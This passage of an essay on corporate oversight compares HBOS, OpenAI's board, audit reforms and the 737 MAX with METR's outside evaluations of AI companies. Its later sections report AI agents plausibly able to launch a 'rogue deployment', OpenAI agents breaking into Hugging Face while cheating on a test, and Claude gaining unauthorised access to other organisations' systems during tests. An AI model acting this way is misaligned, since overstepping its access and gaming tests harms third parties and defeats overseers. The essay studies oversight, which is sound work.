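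The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated the bank, accepted this. It later said that the KPMG staff involved were independent enough and had spent 80 hours interviewing 28 people, according to The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years*. Moore says the KPMG staff missed key witnesses.

HBOS failed in October 2008, and Lloyds took it over with government support. In 2013 a parliamentary commission estimated that the corporate division alone had lost about £25 billion on its loans, a fifth of what it had lent. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) reports that the commission called the board "a model of self-delusion", found that the weakness of the central risk function was "a matter of design, not accident", and held Stevenson, Crosby and Crosby's successor, Andy Hornby, primarily responsible. The commission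 also criticised the FSA for being too reassured by reports from third parties with different interests.

Moore's warning about growth has held up well. Whether he lost his job because of it is still disputed, since a bank with a bad strategy can also have ordinary reasons to replace a manager. But the KPMG inquiry seems to have dealt mainly with how the bank had treated Moore, so even if it had been perfectly independent, the directors would have learned little from it about whether he was right. Inquiries into leadership easily shift in this way from the critic's argument to the critic's treatment, which is easier to investigate and less threatening.

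The directors had other information from the FSA, which had found in 2002 that the bank's risk controls needed strengthening and wrote in June 2006 that the growth strategy posed risks to the whole group. But they also had a reason to discount such warnings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) note in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) that profits had grown by at least 10% in all but one year up to 2006 and that analysts remained positive until early 2007. For several years, the evidence most people looked at seemed to support Crosby over Moore.

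### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors went much further than those of HBOS and dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman. Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, removed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

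More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was credible. Within five days Altman was set to return under a new board made up of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

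It is hard to know why the employees signed. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. Many also admired him, and being one of the few who didn't sign would have been uncomfortable. But the directors had given them almost no evidence to justify the removal, which was a good reason to sign regardless of money or loyalty.

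The directors kept quiet partly because they could investigate Altman only with the help of people who reported to him. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2023 senior executives had brought their own complaints to the outside directors, and Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo, according to testimony later released in court. If the board had questioned staff more widely, Altman would have heard about it and could have organised his defence. By acting in secret, the directors kept control of the decision for one day and then lost the company's support.

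The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary when the review ended in March 2024. According to the summary, Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the old board had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found they had moved too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

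WilmerHale's conclusion is compatible with much of what Toner said. A board that no longer believes what the chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety properly, even if no particular product worries it. The summary does not identify which of the directors' complaints were true, so readers cannot judge whether the directors were right to lose trust. OpenAI's critics had much less information to examine than critics of General Motors, which published Valukas's report on its ignition switches. The General Motors critics could therefore point to evidence they thought he had left out.

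### What OpenAI has changed since

In March 2024, OpenAI added three outside directors and returned Altman to the board. It also strengthened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up a hotline for anonymous reports. Altman at first sat on the new Safety and Security Committee, but left that September, when it became a committee of outside directors led by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

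In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that lets a nonprofit foundation appoint and dismiss the directors of the profit-making company. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the company from releasing a model. The 2023 board had this power only in a less usable form, since its main means of control was to dismiss the chief executive. However, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards when the restructuring closed. Because the committee's job is safety and security, the full boards decide whether the company has the right leader.

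Directors still depend on staff for information, because they can only demand documents they know to ask about. Before the Hugging Face break-in, even the managers handling the problem did not know about another team's warnings, so the directors had little chance of learning of them on their own.

The events of 2023 also made the chief executive harder to remove. Any director who now thinks Altman is wrong knows that most of the staff threatened to leave when he was fired. A future board could do better by gathering evidence openly and explaining its reasons, but it would lose the advantage of surprise.

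### When critics leave

Critics of a company's leadership often find it easier to leave than to argue, and their departures can raise support for the leadership among those who stay. In a hypothetical company of 100 people, 40 think the leadership is wrong. Each year, 30% of the critics and 10% of everyone else leave. After three years, about 14 critics and 44 supporters remain, so support has risen from 60% to 76% although nobody has changed their mind. Recruitment can undo this effect or strengthen it. Bénabou cites the economist Eric Van den Steen's finding that managers with a strong vision tend to attract employees who already share it.

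Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led the team on controlling future AI systems, both left in May. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, OpenAI's AGI safety staff had shrunk by about half. Of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board by then.

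The evidence from 2026 is mostly individual cases, such as those of Andrea Vallone and OpenAI's head of safety. In February Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, left the same week and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. These cases show that critics still leave, but the effect depends on whether they leave faster than other staff, which the cases don't show. Turnover figures don't resolve this either. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its recent recruits and OpenAI 67%, but Anthropic's staff may stay because the company listens to critics or because it hires few of them.

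Critics who leave may also be wrong, or may have other reasons to go. Sutskever's new company raised $1 billion within months. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started a company that raised about $2 billion. Leike joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers and staff and benefits when people think OpenAI is careless. Some of those who left had lost an argument about resources and thought their own work deserved more. A company cannot give every team what it wants, and it will function better if people who fundamentally disagree with its strategy work elsewhere.

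But those who stay have shares and careers at stake too, so motives are a poor guide to which group is right. Checking the leavers' claims is more useful. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI could have refuted this with its own records. The leavers' broader claim that the leadership has the wrong priorities is much harder to check, and many of those best placed to argue it inside the company have gone. Those who speak publicly may also be limited by non-disparagement agreements.

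## External audit: why it matters who picks and pays the auditor

An outsider with access to OpenAI's records could have settled the dispute over how much computing power Leike's team received. In an external audit, a separate organisation checks a company's claims and practices using information the public cannot see. Auditors own no shares in the company and don't depend on it for promotion, but the company usually chooses and pays them, so they risk losing a client if they criticise it.

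### The parts of an audit

Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose chatbot may be leaving lonely users worse off, agrees to an audit. Someone has to make six decisions about the audit, and if the company controls any one of them, it could keep the question of whether to withdraw the chatbot out of the audit.

| Decision | How the company could keep the question out |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | It picks a cybersecurity firm that has never studied users' well-being. |
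| Who pays | It pays well and mentions that next year's contract is still open. |
| Who sets the scope | It asks only about tests that staff ran before launch. |
| What the auditor may see | It hands over average usage figures but no conversation records. |
| Who may publish | It keeps a redaction right and removes the awkward pages as confidential. |
| What follows from a bad finding | It promises only to consider the recommendations. |

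This can work without anyone lying. The cybersecurity firm could be careful and sign a report that contains no false statements. The company may also have respectable reasons for some of its choices, such as privacy and security.

Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, usually under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. They recommend standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

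An invented example shows why payment matters. An auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep that client for another ten years. An unfavorable report would give the client a 50% chance of leaving, so honesty would cost the auditor $5 million on average. If discovery of a false report would cost the auditor $50 million, an auditor who cared only about money would lie whenever the chance of discovery was below 10%. A regulator can assign the auditor, so that an honest report no longer puts future business at risk, and can make discovery more likely by repeating a sample of the auditor's work.

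### The Gujarat experiment

Both changes have been tested in a real industry. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit, and plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years running, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

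Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
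- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

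Towards the end, the researchers also back-checked plants that were still under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts little attention. Only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

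Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported fewer passes under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants responded by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour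 mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks could keep the money and skip the measurements. Under both systems, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year. Some had closed or were not eligible, but the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit.

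In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. J-PAL reports that software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor regulators can choose, and that plants pay a fixed fee. This system may be harder to copy for AI companies. A second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later and find out whether the first team reported honestly. It can also rerun a test on an AI model, but it has no comparable way to check the first team's judgement that managers took a warning seriously.

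### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Financial auditing involves much more money and has a longer history of attempted reform. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so its auditors were relying partly on their own colleagues' work. In February 2001, Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They thought its fees might reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it.

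Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation. But the partner in charge of the account, David Duncan, had built his career on that one client. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist in accounting rules, objected to several of Enron's transactions. In March 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off its Enron work, so Enron got rid of a critic without having to change auditors.

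Andersen did pass on some of its concerns. Duncan wrote in his notes for a 1999 meeting with the audit committee of Enron's board that many of the company's accounting practices "push limits". A Senate subcommittee later found that no member of the audit committee had objected or asked for a second opinion.

In November 2001, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy the following month. Staff at Andersen, its auditor, had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left. Andersen had suffered about the worst penalty an auditor can face, but a severe penalty deters people only if they expect someone to find out what they did.

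Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the Act:

- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- An auditor may not do a client's bookkeeping, internal auditing or several kinds of consulting.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand over after five years.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms and can punish them.

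The company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, wanted to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress left this out. The researchers knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Independent directors may also have been a weaker safeguard than Congress hoped, since Enron's audit committee already consisted of outside directors, with an accounting professor as chairman.

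Researchers disagree about how much harm the non-audit work did. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more of it from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign that managers have manipulated the figures. Others reanalysed the question and disputed the result. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts, and found no consistent link between corrections and fees for internal auditing or for designing computer systems, two of the services the Act had banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors made fewer corrections. The ban may therefore have removed the most visible conflict of interest at Enron but left the more important one, the audit fee itself, in place.

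There is better evidence for inspections, which are the closest thing in the Act to Gujarat's back-checks. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those open to inspection by the board with those in countries that refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat.

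Inspections work less well when auditors know which files the inspectors will open. Staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and revised some of the paperwork in advance, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In 2023, two decades after the Act, the board's inspectors still found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Missing evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong, and the inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, but those are the audits that most need care.

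### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new American airliner as safe. For more than 50 years, it has relied on manufacturers' employees for some of this work, because it has limited staff and the manufacturers' engineers know their own aircraft best. At Boeing, these employees were called authorised representatives, and they were supposed to act for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to the company. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

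The 737 MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected about 600,000 pages of records before writing *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to the report, four of the authorised representatives knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.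 The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives told the FAA about the test.

In June 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one doubted that pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. These problems later brought down both aircraft. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative who raised concerns in 2016 did not report them to the FAA.

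That year Boeing also made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours of approving the redesign, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

The representatives had better access than almost any outside auditor could expect, and at least one of them asked the right questions, but they lacked protection and a dependable way to reach the FAA. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, and more than 520 people took part. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", most of them more than once, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out to Congress that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but employees can know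 how to report a problem and still be afraid to do it. Congress learned of the survey only because a whistleblower handed it over.

The committee acknowledged that in some cases the representatives broke no FAA rule by staying silent, because they had no duty to pass the information on. It also criticised the FAA. In a draft survey of the agency's aviation safety staff in 2020, 43% of respondents said the agency delegated too much to industry. FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and on lightning protection for another aircraft, so an auditor can evidently give in to a company even when it takes no fee from it.

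Delegation does not always end this way. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were doing much of the certification work on their own aircraft. An outside inspector might also never have learned of the simulator test. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also gave the FAA more control over who could represent it and introduced penalties for pressuring those representatives.

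### What the standard leaves out

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules, and they may have been largely right. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that they had followed established processes, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, but that weaknesses in those processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence that the rules were flawed.

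Any audit has this limitation, however independent the auditor is, because auditors compare a company with a standard. Gujarat's auditors measured whether a plant exceeded the legal limits, and their readings could not have shown whether the city would be better off without the plant. Andersen's job was to say whether Enron's accounts followed accounting rules. An honest auditor would have exposed the false profits, but would not have judged whether energy trading was a good business to be in.

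Financial auditors must report serious doubts that a company *can* survive the next year, and they follow accounting standards in assessing this. There is no similar standard for deciding whether an AI company *should* continue.

An audit against an AI company's own safety framework holds the company only to rules it wrote itself, and Anthropic's outside reviews check only whether it followed its main procedures. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well, and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They also want audits to cover addiction to AI and how companies make decisions about safety, which would probably bring the lonely chatbot users within scope. But best practice depends on what other companies do. If no company has ever withdrawn a popular chatbot because it made people lonelier, an auditor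 will find it hard to fault a company for keeping one.

Some of these questions are easier to audit if they are written into the standard in advance. A regulator could require the chatbot company to track its users' well-being and to state how large a decline would lead it to withdraw the product. An auditor could then check the measurements and report whether the decline had passed that point. Similarly, a company could commit to pausing development if its tests produced results it had specified beforehand. In both cases, a company that chooses its own threshold can set it so high that it is unlikely to be reached.

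Mistakes by the leadership are much harder to audit. An auditor could check whether directors received the warnings staff sent them, and whether the chief executive's statements to the board were accurate. That would have been very useful at OpenAI in 2023. But a chief executive can be honest with the board, follow every procedure and still take the company in the wrong direction, and an auditor would have no standard for judging that.

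## Outside evaluators at AI companies

Outside evaluation of AI companies is much newer than financial auditing, and its terms still change from one review to the next. Much of what the public knows about it comes from METR, the nonprofit that Tom Cunningham joined after leaving OpenAI. In October 2025 METR commented on a report that Anthropic had written about its own models, and a year later METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices.

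### How much an audit can prove

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much readers can rely on them. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous checking that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the suggested starting point for frontier AI |
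| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out serious deception | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

A company could pass an AAL-1 audit while hiding something important, because the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. Even a sound result can go out of date within days as the company changes its models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat the finding as expired when those conditions change.

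The paper includes safety decision-making in an audit's scope and recommends that auditors interview staff and see governance records and figures on how the company divides its computing power. An auditor with that access could have found out whether the OpenAI managers who handled the July 2026 outage had seen another team's warning from May. Three METR staff members, including its president, Chris Painter, co-wrote the paper, so METR has helped write the standard others may use to judge its work.

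### METR's first reviews

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams and samples of its test data. METR also interviewed key employees and gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One of METR's questions was whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the work behind it.

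Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its own report, and METR found them reasonable. Anthropic improved the report in response to criticism. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was low. But it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

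METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all the research itself.

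METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic had not shown what it claimed to have shown, and a reader who learned only that METR agreed with the company would miss this more useful finding.

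METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case depended substantially on evidence outside the public report, including internal tests and monitoring. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It had some access to unpublished material for the review, partly through other projects.

### Four companies at once

In these reviews, METR checked an argument that Anthropic had chosen to make. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a more ambitious plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

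The first attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to stop, and it expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

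In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR had already been studying this kind of danger at the relevant companies, although what it had described was slightly different.

None of the four companies could block the industry report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts. The companies could still redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. They could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of their information.

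Silent exits can distort the results. Suppose ten companies join an exercise like this, three turn out to have alarming problems, and two of those three leave without public notice. Readers would see one alarming case among eight companies, or 12.5%, when the true figure was 30%.

METR was open about its compromises. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and said this was why it had offered the silent exit and objected to few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusion, as any careful editor might. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a regulator or customer would probably find them especially useful.

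### A veto that Anthropic did not use

On 20 October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of Anthropic's August risk report. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

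In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk in July had been low, but they credited this mainly to its models being too limited to do catastrophic harm, and less to its safeguards and alignment training. They found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

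Anthropic let this review appear, which shows that it does not veto every harsh review. But the power to veto can still lead reviewers to write more gently, even if they never see it used. The public would also be unable to count the reviews a company had blocked.

### METR inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and urged other frontier companies to do the same. These embedded evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. METR's largest study of Anthropic was already under way.

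METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. For comparison, KPMG interviewed 28 people at HBOS about the dismissal of a single manager. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. By mid-October, six METR employees had equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

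METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

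Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, since faster progress elsewhere is part of the danger METR was studying. But almost any good evidence about how AI speeds up research would also help a rival speed up its own, so the same reason could justify removing nearly everything that would let a reader check METR's judgement.

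In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He read METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish, which readers would have to take on trust.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The study also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately.

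In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

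The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But someone who read only that statement could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. They would have known that Anthropic was unsure, but not that Anthropic thought the factor might already be above two.

This mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR asked in public whether Anthropic's models had already crossed it. The wording of the public report had made this look less likely than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as saying that, from reading METR's report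 and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

METR itself estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

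When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. The public numbers are therefore consistent with a much smaller acceleration, and a sceptic cannot examine the redacted evidence that helped persuade METR that the acceleration was larger.

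The August and November figures also measure different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI, while METR compared the present with the past. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, progress would now run at 1.2 without that extra help, so AI is making it about 1.7 times as fast. Including the help AI already gave before October 2025 would raise this rough figure. Anthropic could therefore be right to say "less than two" even if METR is right that progress has doubled, and whether the company has crossed a threshold may depend on which comparison the threshold uses.

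Access clearly improved the estimate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe.

It also took time. METR gave its verdict on the July models 16 weeks after the date they represent. If Anthropic really is progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress in those weeks as it once made in seven months.

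### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is absurd because a bank cannot remove its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

Gyges also argues that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are the companies' main product and would cost a great deal to buy.

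Gyges's argument about METR's funding is weaker. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, gave money to a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits that he cannot prove it. Even if he is right, a donor who owns part of Anthropic might want an honest evaluation of it.

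A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looks for in evaluators. They need expertise in testing frontier models, including how such tests can go wrong. They also need independence, meaning they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR says that donations fund its work, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest.

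METR can survive without Anthropic's money, but it can't study Anthropic's internal models without the company's permission. One commenter on the *Frontier Risk Report* thought METR needed the companies more than they needed METR.

The two sides partly disagree about what METR is for. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything. The stronger claim, that METR is no check at all, is hard to reconcile with what METR has published. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it told the public that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. A captured evaluator would probably have been less critical. But outsiders can't tell what METR saw and chose not to mention, and it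 has admitted withholding some minor criticisms.

The arrangement also lacks most of the safeguards that made Gujarat's auditors honest. Anthropic chooses its evaluator, and nobody repeats a sample of METR's work to check its conclusions.

An evaluator can be useful before it finds anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR needed no authority for this to happen, because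 Anthropic's staff noticed the gap in their own investigation while assembling files for somebody else to read.

### Other companies and government testers

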